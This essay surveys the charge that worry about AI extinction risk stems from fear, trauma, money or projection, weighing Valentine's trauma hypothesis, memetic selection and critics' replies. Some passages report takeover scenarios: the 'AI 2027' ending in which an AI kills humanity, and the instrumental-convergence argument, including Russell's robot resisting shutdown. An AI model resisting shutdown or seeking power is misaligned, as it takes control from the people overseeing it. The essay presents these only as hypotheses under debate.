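# Is concern about AI risk driven by psychology? The charge, the evidence and the replies

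## The people, the belief and the charge against them

AI risk advocates argue publicly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and that people should act now to prevent it. They expect AI companies to build systems that outperform humans at nearly every intellectual task, possibly within a few years. They think nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, and that a capable enough system with the wrong goals could take control from humans or kill them. Many want developers to slow down until someone learns how to make these systems reliably pursue the intended goals.

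A concrete version is "AI 2027", a scenario that a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes one of its endings, in which an AI that seems safe brings cures for most diseases and ends poverty. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because humans have become an obstacle to its expansion.

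Pinker thinks most AI catastrophe scenarios are preposterous, and he supports this with arguments about the nature of intelligence. Other critics also try to explain why people believe in the risk. They attribute the belief to fear or personal distress, to the money and attention that alarm brings in, or to a religious cast of mind looking for a new apocalypse. These explanations are claims about a group of people, so judging them requires evidence about those people.

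### Who the advocates are

Much of the early argument took place in the rationalist community, the network around the website LessWrong, whose members share an interest in clear reasoning and the biases that distort it. *The Social and Intellectual Context of AI Doomerism* (2023), a post on the history blog Book and Sword, names several people in the community: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who has done more than anyone to spread the idea that AI could kill everybody. In his *Book Review* of Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the community as skewing male and comfortably off. Aaronson is sympathetic to the community, and Chivers counts him as a member.

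Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and it has funded much of the work on AI risk. Many rationalists are also effective altruists. But a person can accept the movement's founding idea and reject the worry about extinction, as Pinker does. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he says he shares Alexander's commitment to rationality and effective altruism, at least "in their original, lower-case versions".

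Alignment researchers work on the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Some came to the field through LessWrong and others through ordinary computer science. They work both inside and outside the AI companies, and some have moved between the two. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 62-page record of a debate on strategy between Dario Amodei, Yudkowsky and others in October 2013. Amodei now runs the AI company Anthropic, but he did not work in the technology industry at the time. Paul Christiano, once Amodei's colleague on the safety team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, left in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit.

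Some senior scientists came to the worry late in their careers and by another route. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their part in inventing deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. LeCun is not worried, but Hinton and Bengio both began to warn the public in 2023. Bengio told TIME that the two had reached much the same conclusion "without talking to each other".

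The differences matter because a description that fits one of these groups may not fit another. Alexander has complained about critics who say that advocates "can't be trusted because we live 'unconventional lifestyles'". Pinker quotes this complaint and denies that it applies to him. Even if the remark about lifestyles is true of a social scene, it has no obvious bearing on a Montreal professor who was 59 when TIME interviewed him and had spent his career in universities.

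The advocates also disagree about how likely disaster is. They often state their view as a p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a similar disaster. Alexander has put his between one in five and one in three. He reports that Hinton has said between 10% and 50%, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 to warn about AI, says about 80%. Christiano spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. That figure is conditional on AI reaching human level, so anyone who doubts this will happen soon should expect a lower chance of doom over the same period. People quote these numbers side by side, though they often measure different things.

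Timelines are forecasts of when AI will match or exceed human abilities. They are separate from p(doom), since a person can have short timelines and a low p(doom), or the reverse. Here too a single number can mislead. When "AI 2027" was published, 2027 was its modal forecast, the single most likely year. Its authors' medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. When a LessWrong writer suggested 2028 as a date for taking stock, the first commenter objected that most people they knew with fairly short timelines had 2032 to 2037 in mind. A critic who treats 2027 as the community's prediction is therefore criticizing only its shorter timelines.

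### Four claims that critics run together

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. The security writer Nathan Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the claim "absolutely preposterous" and said Coxon was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". Hamiel also promised to answer some of Coxon's statements directly, so he was not relying on the diagnosis alone. But he put a judgement about the world and a judgement about a man's mind in the same sentence, and a reader could easily take either as support for the other.

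Four different claims tend to travel together in this way:

1. Emotion moves some advocates.
2. Emotion explains why the community as a whole believes what it does.
3. The community's estimates of the risk are therefore exaggerated.
4. The risk is therefore not real.

Critics can replace emotion with money, status or religious longing without changing the steps of the argument. Each step needs its own evidence.

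Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay in October 2025 in which he called himself "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. This nearly establishes claim 1 in his case, but it leaves open whether fear led him to his view or the view made him afraid, as a bad medical scan frightens someone who reads it.

To argue from Clark to claim 2, a critic would have to show that fear tends to come before the belief across the community. The critic could help support this by showing, for instance, that anxious people adopt the belief more often than calm people who have encountered the same arguments.

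Even if the critic shows that, claim 3 still requires some way to check the estimates, such as a record of how past forecasts turned out, because frightened people sometimes exaggerate a danger and sometimes notice one that others have missed. Claim 4 does not follow even if the estimates are far too high. If a community puts the risk at 50% and the right figure is 5%, claim 3 is true and claim 4 is false, and a 5% chance of extinction would still be an emergency. Inferring from a belief's origin that it is false is called the genetic fallacy.

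A person can accept some of the claims without accepting them all. The LessWrong writer Valentine, who has been in the community since 2011, suspects in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) that old emotional pain affects how the community sees AI and makes the danger look more dire than it is. He still calls the concern real, and he entertains claims 1 to 3 but denies claim 4.

Claim 4 belongs to what people in this debate call the object level, which covers whether AI is dangerous, as opposed to questions about the people who discuss it. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander keeps the two apart. He first answers Pinker's object-level arguments, including the argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that can simply grow past the human level. Only then, he says, will he turn to "directly impugning your honor", which is a question about Pinker himself.

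### How a belief can outrun the evidence

The second and third claims need a mechanism by which a whole community could end up with a belief that its evidence does not support. Critics and advocates both mention three such mechanisms, which work in quite different places.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased towards a conclusion that the reasoner wants or needs. A researcher who has spent ten years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe has some reason to discount arguments that the catastrophe was never coming, and may do so without noticing.

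A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people observed are not a random sample of the people one wants to know about. Suppose a thousand people read the same arguments and come away with estimates scattered around 5%. If the fifty with the highest estimates go to work on AI safety and the rest do not, a survey of the field will find estimates well above 5%, even though nobody in it reasoned badly. Nobody could tell from the survey whether the fifty were the most credulous of the thousand or the most perceptive.

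Memetic selection is the spread of ideas according to how well they hold attention and get repeated, whether or not they are true. "AI could kill us all by the end of the decade" makes a more striking post than "the probability is perhaps a few per cent, with wide uncertainty", so the public will hear the first claim far more often, even if most researchers would endorse only the second.

The last two mechanisms don't require anyone to be anxious, greedy or dishonest, so claim 3 could be true even if claims 1 and 2 are false. A community of calm, honest people could still overstate the danger because of how it recruits and what its members repeat. Critics who look only for neurosis would miss this possibility, and advocates can't rule it out by showing that they are calm.

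### A short history of the charge

The charge predates the technology it now concerns. In the 1990s and 2000s, a loose movement of technologists looked forward to the Singularity, a moment when machines smarter than people would begin to improve themselves and history would become unpredictable. Sceptics called it "the rapture of the nerds", a phrase the novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used as the title of a 2012 book. The sceptics were mocking hope as much as fear. AI risk advocacy developed partly within that movement. Yudkowsky's research organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was previously called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Valentine remembers the mood around it in 2011 as excited.

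In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the joke became a serious accusation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had petitioned for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems, and Yudkowsky had written in TIME that the petition did not go far enough. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology panics, replied in Techdirt with *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023). She accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of using fear as marketing, and Yudkowsky and others of making a career of panic. She took the phrase "apocalyptic religion" from LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta.

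Weiss-Blatt also tried to define "doomer", a usually hostile label for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. Her criteria included inventing scenarios without evidence, too much science fiction, and asking frightened people for money. This definition includes the psychological charge, so calling someone a doomer already assumes an explanation for the person's belief. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who feared AI misinformation but doubted that robots would take over, had asked whether he counted, and Weiss-Blatt said he did not. Two months later the Book and Sword post, whose writer did not admire the community, complained that much of the criticism was "hyperbolic, very personal" and mixed unverified claims with matters of public record.

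By 2025 the charge had reached government. After Clark published the essay admitting his fear, David Sacks, the White House's AI "czar", accused Anthropic in a post of pursuing "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to suit the companies it is supposed to restrain, for instance through rules that only large firms can afford to follow. The accusation was part of a fight over state laws. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of them, which he said was hurting start-ups. Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Lee (2025) noted in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the attack intensified a frustration that had been building for months.

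Coxon's resignation the following September brought the largest wave of concern so far. His post had more than 150 million views within days. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that lab staff, American lawmakers and the European Union called for limits on AI that week, so by then the worry had spread well beyond the groups that began it.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, replied at a defence conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop". He attributed the alarm to "fear of data centers, fear of change", gathered "in one well-written tweet". This is claim 2, and he offered no evidence for it. He also addressed the risks themselves, arguing that markets and cooperation between industry and government could contain the harms. Michael was hardly a neutral observer. According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon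 Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of its AI.

President Trump went further on 14 September and called the warnings a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) connects this with a story already popular among Trump's allies in Silicon Valley, in which a "Doomer Industrial Complex" manufactures the panic. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the reaction to the latest warnings was a coordinated "psyop", and Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

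Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more careful. He praised Coxon's "great courage" and said predictions of the end of the world were "not grounded in science". But a few days earlier, he had asked about alarm over AI and cybersecurity, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem". Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, points out that Nvidia has an enormous stake in AI's continued success.

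Lennard (2026) makes a left-wing version of the charge in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, arguing that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

These accusations are hard to reconcile, because Michael's version requires advocates to be sincere and frightened, while a psyop requires them to spread a fear they do not feel. If Coxon's warning was a performance, there is nothing in his psychology to explain. A critic may believe the first accusation of some advocates and the second of others, but then has to say which advocates are sincere.

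Coxon anticipated the second accusation. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in the post, which Rebecca Solnit (2026) quotes at length in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear in private. Nobody else can check his report of these conversations. If it is accurate, though, people at the top of these companies have been playing down their fear in public, whereas a hoax would require them to exaggerate it.

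## The view that fear, distress or projection drives the belief

The fullest case that AI risk advocates are sincere but distressed comes from a member of their own community, Michael "Valentine" Smith. He helped found the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit whose workshops taught habits of clear thinking and led a fair number of people into alignment research. In 2022 he made the case in a post for readers whose fear of AI was making them ill and who wanted a way to stop. Three years later, in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he put a milder version to the whole community, as a hypothesis it should find a way to check.

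He was describing himself first. He recalls that in 2015 and 2016, even how CFAR dealt with rubbish at its workshops seemed to affect whether humanity would survive. The feeling was often thrilling, but at other times he collapsed into despair. He got out only through a breakdown that included severe depression and a brush with suicide.

### From an old pain to the end of the world

Valentine's mechanism starts with a pain that a person cannot bear to feel. In the 2025 version the pain dates from infancy, before the child has words or even a concept of its mother as a separate person. A small infant can't remember the pain as an event, the way an adult can remember going unheld at six, so Valentine supposes that it later colours how the whole world looks. He isn't attached to these details and offers them as one example from a family of similar mechanisms.

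The pain keeps the body in fight-or-flight, with the heart beating faster and the muscles ready for an attacker. This state helps with dangers that a person can escape by acting within minutes. In the 2022 post, Valentine argues that if it lasts for months over a danger that rushing about will not reduce, this is a sign that the person is not perceiving the situation accurately.

A commenter offered a counterexample in which someone locked in a room will die of thirst in a few days unless they open a five-digit combination lock. Trying every code, at one a second, would take about 28 hours, so the danger is mortal and action will help, but not within minutes. Another reader replied that Valentine meant only the pounding heart, which doesn't help anyone turn a dial. That defence works, but it narrows the claim. Few advocates would deny that panic is useless against AI, but people often panic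 uselessly about real dangers, so its uselessness doesn't show that the panic is caused by something other than the danger.

Next, in Valentine's account, the frightened person finds something for the fear to be about. AI is big enough to explain the feeling and complicated enough to keep a clever mind busy. Valentine compares the resulting pattern to addiction. Thinking hard about AI strategy distracts the person from the sensation without addressing its cause, so the sensation returns and the person thinks harder. From then on, any trace of the old pain seems to be about AI. He believes rationalists are especially prone to this because intense thinking is their preferred way to avoid noticing their bodies.

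Then, in Valentine's account, the person meets others in the same state. They tell each other how horrifying the situation is, and to the infant inside, this feels a little like being answered. But nobody has picked the infant up, so it cries louder, which it can only do by making the world look worse. The group's sense of doom keeps rising. Valentine uses a friend's comparison to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise for ever. He also recalls rationalist parties in the 2010s where the talk drifted to infinite torture and other horrors of no practical relevance, as if the horror itself excited people.

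Valentine's best illustration comes from a retreat he attended in about 2015. He was explaining to one of the facilitators that humanity was ignoring its real problems. The man said he didn't understand all of it, but that Valentine seemed upset, and asked if he could give him a hug. Valentine started to cry. He still thinks his ideas that day were sensible, but he also thinks that underneath them he was simply upset. The story makes it plausible that both can be true of one person, but it doesn't show whether the upset had shaped the ideas.

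Valentine's best guess is that the degree of doom is "exaggerated but not fabricated". When a commenter took him to be dismissing AI risk as projection, he put the chance that it is projection above zero but close to it. He compares the community to someone having a panic attack in a burning building. The fire is real, but the panic makes it harder to deal with.

This is also why he thinks people can't answer him with further arguments for the danger. A community would find its arguments compelling whether it had judged the danger correctly or was projecting its terror onto the world. He wants an observation that would differ between the two cases, and suggested early 2028 as a time to look.

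One commenter thought this set up a false choice, because terror can be present or absent whether or not doom is coming. If the community discovered that it was terrified, the commenter argued, it should trust some of its arguments less, but it would still have to estimate the danger from the rest. Someone who began with a 5–20% chance of doom within ten years might end up a little lower and keep doing much the same work. Valentine agreed that this made sense from the outside, but worried that people on the inside might have to deal with the terror before they could make the estimate at all.

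### Believers who don't feel it

Many readers looked for the feelings Valentine described and did not find them. After the 2022 post, one who thought AI likely to wipe out humanity said his inner experience was nothing like the one described. Another said he had never been drawn to stories about saving the world and would much rather build new things. A third wondered whether his calm meant that he didn't really believe in the danger. He pictured the catastrophe to see if it frightened him, and felt something closer to quiet sadness.

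Yudkowsky, the community's most influential pessimist, describes in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* how he decided at about the age of nine not to become the dramatic character that a clichéd author would write in his place. He argues that an intelligent protagonist would gain nothing by choosing to "amplify their own distress about an apocalypse". If his account is accurate, he has spent most of his life practising the opposite of what Valentine describes.

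Other people have the distress without the belief. In the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a man with a lifelong anxiety disorder said he wasn't very worried about AI. Another commenter called himself grimmer and more traumatized than most of the community, yet expected advanced AI much later than most of them did. Valentine replied that most trauma doesn't produce alcoholics either, since that takes a particular kind of trauma, certain ways of coping and the right opportunities. That is a fair answer about one man. It works less well as a general defence, because each added condition makes it harder to say who should hold the belief if the theory is right.

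Self-reports are weak evidence in any case. Anna Salamon, another co-founder of CFAR, describes conversations she had over many years in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020). She writes that many people who told her AI risk was only abstract to them burst into tears, or showed some other strong emotion, when someone asked them certain questions. So some of the calm commenters may be less calm than they think. But a critic who dismisses every report of calm for this reason is no longer treating self-reports as evidence.

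Valentine accepts that his account may not fit any given commenter, but he suspects that it fits a large share of the community, perhaps a majority. One commenter suggested estimating this share by looking at what people choose to talk about. The commenter argued that timelines, or forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, matter for strategy but matter even more emotionally, because they bear on how long one has to live. Technical interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside AI systems, is useful but has no such emotional pull. People driven by emotion should therefore spend more time discussing timelines than the topic's usefulness justifies. The commenter thought, based on this test, that Valentine was basically right about one group, probably the larger one, and basically wrong about another.

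This was an impression rather than a count. People also have ordinary reasons to talk about dates, such as having to decide whether to start a PhD. Still, the test is useful because it looks at behaviour, which anyone can check, and because it could have produced evidence against Valentine's claim.

### Fear as a bad adviser

The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed with much of the 2022 post, including that decisions driven by deep fear often turn out badly and that many rationalists live in a state of emergency that doesn't help them think. He even said that paying attention to his body had helped him get over his annoyance with the post. But he rejected its all-or-nothing framing, in which a person is either caught in an illusion or free of it. He suspected that people who were still coming to terms with their fears had done nearly all the good work in history.

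Ngo also criticized the belief that people must deal with their trauma before doing anything useful. He said this idea itself spreads easily and takes up a person's whole attention, and he thought it resembled the belief that one must keep track of everything for AI to go well. Valentine replied that he didn't expect anyone to heal completely first, but he insisted that people caught in this particular illusion had to see through it, because otherwise everything they did would partly serve to distract them from the pain.

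Ngo thinks fear mainly harms people's decisions, which leaves open whether it also inflates their estimates of AI risk. A frightened researcher might put the risk at a reasonable 10% and still waste two years on a hopeless project because it felt urgent. So bad decisions made under stress don't show that the estimate is too high.

A harsher objection was that the 2022 post counted disagreement as a symptom. Valentine had written that a reader who needed an answer about the real AI problem was speaking from the addiction, so even a good argument for the danger would count as further proof of addiction. One critic pointed out that the same treatment would work on a baseball fan who cared too much about the Red Sox. Others called this Bulverism, the habit of assuming that opponents are wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong.

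The 2025 version, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, is more careful. Valentine admits that a community free of the problem he describes might find it hard to prove that it was, and says that anyone who is really sure of the AI problem could sensibly ignore him. When challenged, he also moved to a different kind of claim. One reader found it annoying and impossible to refute when a critic refuses to answer someone's arguments on the grounds that they are caught in a trauma narrative. The same reader did not object to a critic saying that, from where he stands, he can't tell whether the other person is right or has fallen for an idea that spreads well. That claim is about the critic's own evidence, so the other person can respond by supplying more.

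None of this explains why senior scientists are worried about AI. A commenter found it implausible that childhood trauma had led accomplished researchers to conclude from the evidence that AI might kill everyone, yet left their judgement intact on questions with checkable answers. Hinton and Bengio won their Turing Award for work that other people could test. Valentine has no specific reply to this objection, and his defenders mostly dropped the claim about infancy and looked for a mechanism that depends less on childhood experience.

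### Coping, spreading and belonging

In a comment on the 2025 post, Nate Showell argued that pessimism can be an excuse for neglecting everyday problems. He described people who spend hours on videos blaming capitalism or civilizational decline for everything while their bills go unpaid and their dishes pile up. An apocalypse is the best excuse, in his view, because it makes every smaller problem look pointless and lets people feel brave for facing it while they avoid their chores. For many people who come across the idea of AI doom, Showell thought this was a likelier source of its appeal than anything that happened before they could talk.

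If Showell is right, the belief should bring some relief, whereas Valentine's account implies that it should go with agitation. Showell's account also implies that the strongest believers should have a backlog of unpleasant but manageable tasks, and that giving them dull, concrete work should weaken their belief.

Showell's theory is a poor fit for people who work on AI risk for a living. In the same thread, several of them argued about whether 70-hour weeks were wise, and one reported having worked about as hard as he could since 2015. He expected to work equally hard if his timelines grew by fifteen years. Long hours can also be a form of avoidance, but Showell's theory is about people who have given up. It better fits remarks Valentine says he hears, such as that there is no point in saving for retirement. Even that remark is ambiguous, because a person who had calmly concluded that the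 world would end by 2035 would also stop saving.

A second alternative is memetic selection, which doesn't depend on private motives. Valentine told one critic that he didn't care much about trauma in particular, but was struck that dire predictions seemed to spread better because they were dire. A sympathetic commenter argued that this should affect AI risk more than most subjects. People often have to weigh how likely an outcome is against how much it matters, but they are bad at telling a one-in-a-million chance from no chance at all. An outcome of enormous value or horror can therefore weigh heavily in their decisions even when the evidence for it is thin.

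If so, people who expect AI to end death and poverty should be as overconfident as those who expect doom, and for the same reason. There is also some evidence of a gap between what researchers believe and what the public hears, which memetic selection should produce. A commenter pointed out that the most alarming forecasts had their own websites, animations and videos, while more moderate ones did not. The commenter who had objected to 2028 as too early agreed that public coverage leaned towards very short timelines. He partly defended this on the grounds that if AI is coming in two years, people have to act now, so the early dates deserve extra attention. Someone else replied that a frightening forecast is very unlikely to attract only as much extra attention as it deserves.

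One exchange in the thread illustrates the process. A commenter wrote that a single breakthrough would close at least half the remaining distance to human-level AI. He said he had candidates in mind but wouldn't name them because he feared someone would build them. Valentine replied that he couldn't tell an honest report from an idea that spreads because people are fixated on doom, so he filed it under "Well, maybe" and mostly ignored it. The commenter had reasons for his view. He evaluated AI models for a living, sometimes running a quarter of a million requests a day, and had recorded his predictions to keep himself honest. But readers could see none of that. Another participant complained that nobody can refute scary ideas if people keep them secret. The commenter and Valentine may both have been behaving responsibly, but the public still received a frightening claim without the details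 needed to check it.

Advocates reply that if an idea had spread only because it was exciting, experts would reject it on examination, as they do cranks' theories. One commenter argued that a 2023 statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, in which leading AI scientists called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, ruled out that explanation. The statement is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that a clever argument fooled amateurs. Valentine answered that even if the danger is real, that doesn't show how much the belief spread because it was frightening. Both points are sound, so the size of the memetic effect remains unknown.

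A third group of explanations holds that people adopt the belief for companionship. The commenter who called himself grim thought people came to short timelines less from trauma than from loneliness. He argued that people with unusual beliefs can't easily work alongside those who don't share them, and that worrying together gave rationalists a shared purpose they otherwise lacked. Another commenter suspected that people enjoyed belonging to a small group that knows a secret. If either is right, people should tend to adopt the belief after befriending those who hold it, and to lose it after moving away from them. Bengio's remark that he and Hinton reached their conclusions without talking to each other is some evidence against this view, though the two men are hardly typical of the people at LessWrong meetups.

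### Machines that resemble their makers

Valentine uses "projection" to mean that people project a feeling onto the world, while other critics use it to mean that people project human nature onto machines. In the second sense, believers are mistaken about what AI is like, whether or not they are distressed.

Pinker made the charge in 2015, in an essay for the website Edge. He argued that people who imagine AI catastrophe project a domineering male psychology onto the concept of intelligence. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and it doesn't come with any particular end, let alone a wish to overthrow one's masters. Humans have both intelligence and a desire to dominate because they evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. Pinker found it telling that technologists seldom imagined an AI with a more feminine character, able to solve problems and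 uninterested in conquest. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in *Scientific American* in 2019. They wrote that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals and that engineers have no need to build it into machines.

If this explanation is right, believers should describe AI as ambitious, resentful or proud, and should worry less once they picture a machine without those traits. That is probably true of many people who learned about AI from the *Terminator* films, but it doesn't fit the argument that advocates have made since at least 2008, when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published an analysis of what pursuing almost any goal would require. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee. Even without pride or a survival instinct, the robot has a reason to stop people from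 switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

More money, more computing power and less interference help with most goals, so a sufficiently capable system might seek all of them even if power isn't itself one of its goals. In the ending of "AI 2027" that Pinker quotes, the AI kills people because they are in its way. Pinker objects to this argument by asking why anyone would give a machine one goal and let it pursue that goal without limit. That objection is about how engineers will build AI, and it doesn't rely on the male psychology of the people who worry about it.

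This reply does not answer the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's version of the charge. In a 2017 article for BuzzFeed News, he discussed the standard thought experiment in which an AI pursues a harmless goal, such as picking strawberries, until it has destroyed civilization. Chiang thought this AI resembled a technology company, pursuing growth at any cost without considering whether it should. He argued that when Silicon Valley's leaders tried to imagine a mind greater than their own, they imagined their own way of doing business without the restraints. His version challenges the argument from goals itself, because it explains why a certain group of people would find it natural for an intelligent system to keep trying to increase one number forever.

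If Chiang is right, the belief should be most common among people immersed in start-up culture and rarer among, say, civil servants or monks. Even so, advocates can use the resemblance between companies and the AI they fear. Some companies have done great harm while chasing a single measure of success, even though they are made up of people with consciences. Advocates can take this as evidence that the pattern is real and that intelligence doesn't prevent it.

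Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI since the 2000s, thinks the fear of AI is mostly a fear of the future. He argues that values change from one generation to the next, so our distant descendants would appal us with or without AI, just as our ancestors would have found us strange and in some ways appalling. He sees advanced AIs as a kind of descendant that may arrive sooner than expected, and he suspects that people fear them out of an old wariness of outsiders.

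If Hanson's explanation is right, someone who fears AI should be equally disturbed by human descendants whose values had drifted just as far from ours, and should feel better after coming to see AIs as family. A survey could test the first prediction. Many advocates would say they could accept descendants with very different values. They object to a scenario in which people now alive die within a decade, and seeing AIs as family would not change that. The explanation better fits milder worries about a world in which humans survive but no longer matter much.

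### Does distress cause the belief or follow from it?

Every theory that attributes the belief to distress faces the difficulty that Clark's admission of fear raised. Even proof that believers are unusually unhappy would not show whether the unhappiness or the belief came first.

Salamon describes people whose belief came before their distress. Over twelve years she had talked with "small hundreds" of people who were starting to take seriously the idea that AI could transform or end everything. She guesses that this is often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. People who have just become atheists sometimes doubt for a while whether they should get out of bed or care about their friends, because the reasons they had learned involved God and they need time to find others. People who had just accepted the AI argument went through something similar.

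Her examples are small and convincing. Someone wonders whether they can still buy hot cocoa when the money could go towards saving the world. Someone sits on a beach with friends, beer and a guitar because rest was on their to-do list, and can't remember how to enjoy it. People stopped learning mathematics for fun, or found that their jobs no longer felt meaningful. Some began to ask whether honesty still mattered when so much was at stake. In all these cases the person had been living an ordinary life, and the distress began after they encountered the idea.

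Many people also told Salamon that they chose not to think much about AI scenarios in case it destabilized them, and she suspects that some of them could have done useful technical work. This selection effect runs against the usual accusation, because if fragile people avoid the subject, those who stay will be steadier on average than everyone who has heard the argument. The community could then look fairly calm in a survey even though the belief had badly upset many people when they first encountered it.

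Salamon also concedes a point to the critics, though it has little to do with distress. People have rough habits that protect them from nonsense, such as saying "I don't know" when they lack proper evidence, or backing away from ideas that feel wrong. Those habits also stop people from thinking about AI, so Yudkowsky's essays and CFAR's workshops sometimes weakened them. Salamon calls this disabling parts of the "epistemic immune system", and she acknowledges that it can leave a person less able to spot certain false claims later. A community that recruited this way could come to overestimate the danger even if none of its members were anxious.

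Salamon saw only people who came to her or to CFAR, and she couldn't know how they would have fared otherwise. The same problem is worse in Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), which describes her time as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 2015 to 2017 and her psychotic break in October 2017. She believed that she was evil by nature and had destroyed large parts of the world, and she lay still for days because she feared that moving would hurt someone. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital, two weeks in a halfway house and then months in severe depression.

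Taylor counts at least three other people in the immediate circle of MIRI and CFAR who entered psychiatric institutions, and she describes two suicides in the wider Berkeley community. She also says most people around the two organizations had no such breakdown. Whether four hospitalizations is a high number depends on the size of the circle, and Taylor points out that CFAR's had no clear boundary.

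Taylor's own explanation concerns how people around her acted on the belief. In early 2017 a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in five to fifteen years, and MIRI's leaders also came to expect it soon. MIRI grew secretive, and Taylor and her colleagues were told not to ask what the others were working on. People discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when AI might arrive, because they thought it could bring the danger closer. She suggests it was unsurprising that, after more than a year of considering whether a blog post might help to end the world, she came to think her private thoughts could do it.

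Taylor's breakdown is hard to use as an example of distress causing belief, because she was more sceptical than her colleagues. She thought AI was probably further off than they did, and says they put a lot of effort into changing her mind. Her account fits better with the idea that her distress came from living among people who held the belief and enforced its consequences.

Replies to Taylor's post offered other causes. Scott Alexander blamed a charismatic former head of MIRI who told people that society had corrupted and traumatized them. He also blamed the psychedelic drugs that some in the man's circle took. A friend of the man objected that any link between spending time with him and mental illness was probably "a selection effect rather than causal", since he sought out people with unusual minds. Alexander later interviewed many of those involved and withdrew the accusation. The people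 he spoke to had other risk factors, such as a family history or heavy drug use. Taylor had by then answered in *Occupational Infohazards* that she had taken psychedelics before she talked much with the man, and already felt that people around her were behaving harmfully. She said that talking to him about it had been a relief.

Another reply blamed the breakdowns on the former MIRI head's persuasive arguments that work on effective altruism or AI safety achieved little, a cause nobody else had suggested. Its writer had noticed that many rationalists based their sense of being good people on this work. One unemployed programmer had refused to start a company with the writer unless it worked on alignment. If the writer was right, some people broke down because they were losing faith in the work that gave their lives a purpose, much as Salamon's new atheists had lost their faith.

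The culture of self-improvement may have hurt people independently of AI. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes an implicit promise in Yudkowsky's founding essays, that readers who learned the art of thinking would become brilliant and happy and help shape humanity's future. Someone who believes this but whose thinking doesn't improve has reason to be miserable and to try drastic remedies. Taylor says her break came while she was using psychedelics to fix several deep problems at once.

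None of these people could run the comparison that would separate the causes. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested giving people a standard mood questionnaire, and recording their heart rates with a smartwatch if self-report seems untrustworthy. If people felt worse after becoming convinced of AI risk and better after changing their minds, that would suggest that belief affects mood. The commenter also proposed checking whether people who take up exercise or meditation become less likely to believe in the risk, which would suggest that mood affects belief.

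The thread contains two small pieces of such evidence. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", had recently moved his forecasts later and said it was really nice, psychologically, to have timelines that were lengthening again. Another commenter, who took doom before 2030 seriously, described relaxing by default until some announcement from OpenAI forced him to check whether he had been wrong to be optimistic. Both men's moods seem to have changed in response to the news.

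Even a proper study of this kind could miss a feedback loop between belief and fear. A person might meet the argument, judge the risk at 5% and become frightened as a result. The fear might then lead them to spend time with other frightened people, and their estimate might rise to 30%. Fear would have produced most of the final estimate, as Valentine suspects, even though belief came first, as in Salamon's account. To detect this, researchers would have to record people's estimates as well as their moods, starting before they joined the community. They would also have to account for the many other ways in which people who exercise and meditate differ from people who don't. Valentine liked the proposal for a study and offered to help design it, but thought he was poorly suited to carrying it out.

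## The view that attention, money and status reward alarm

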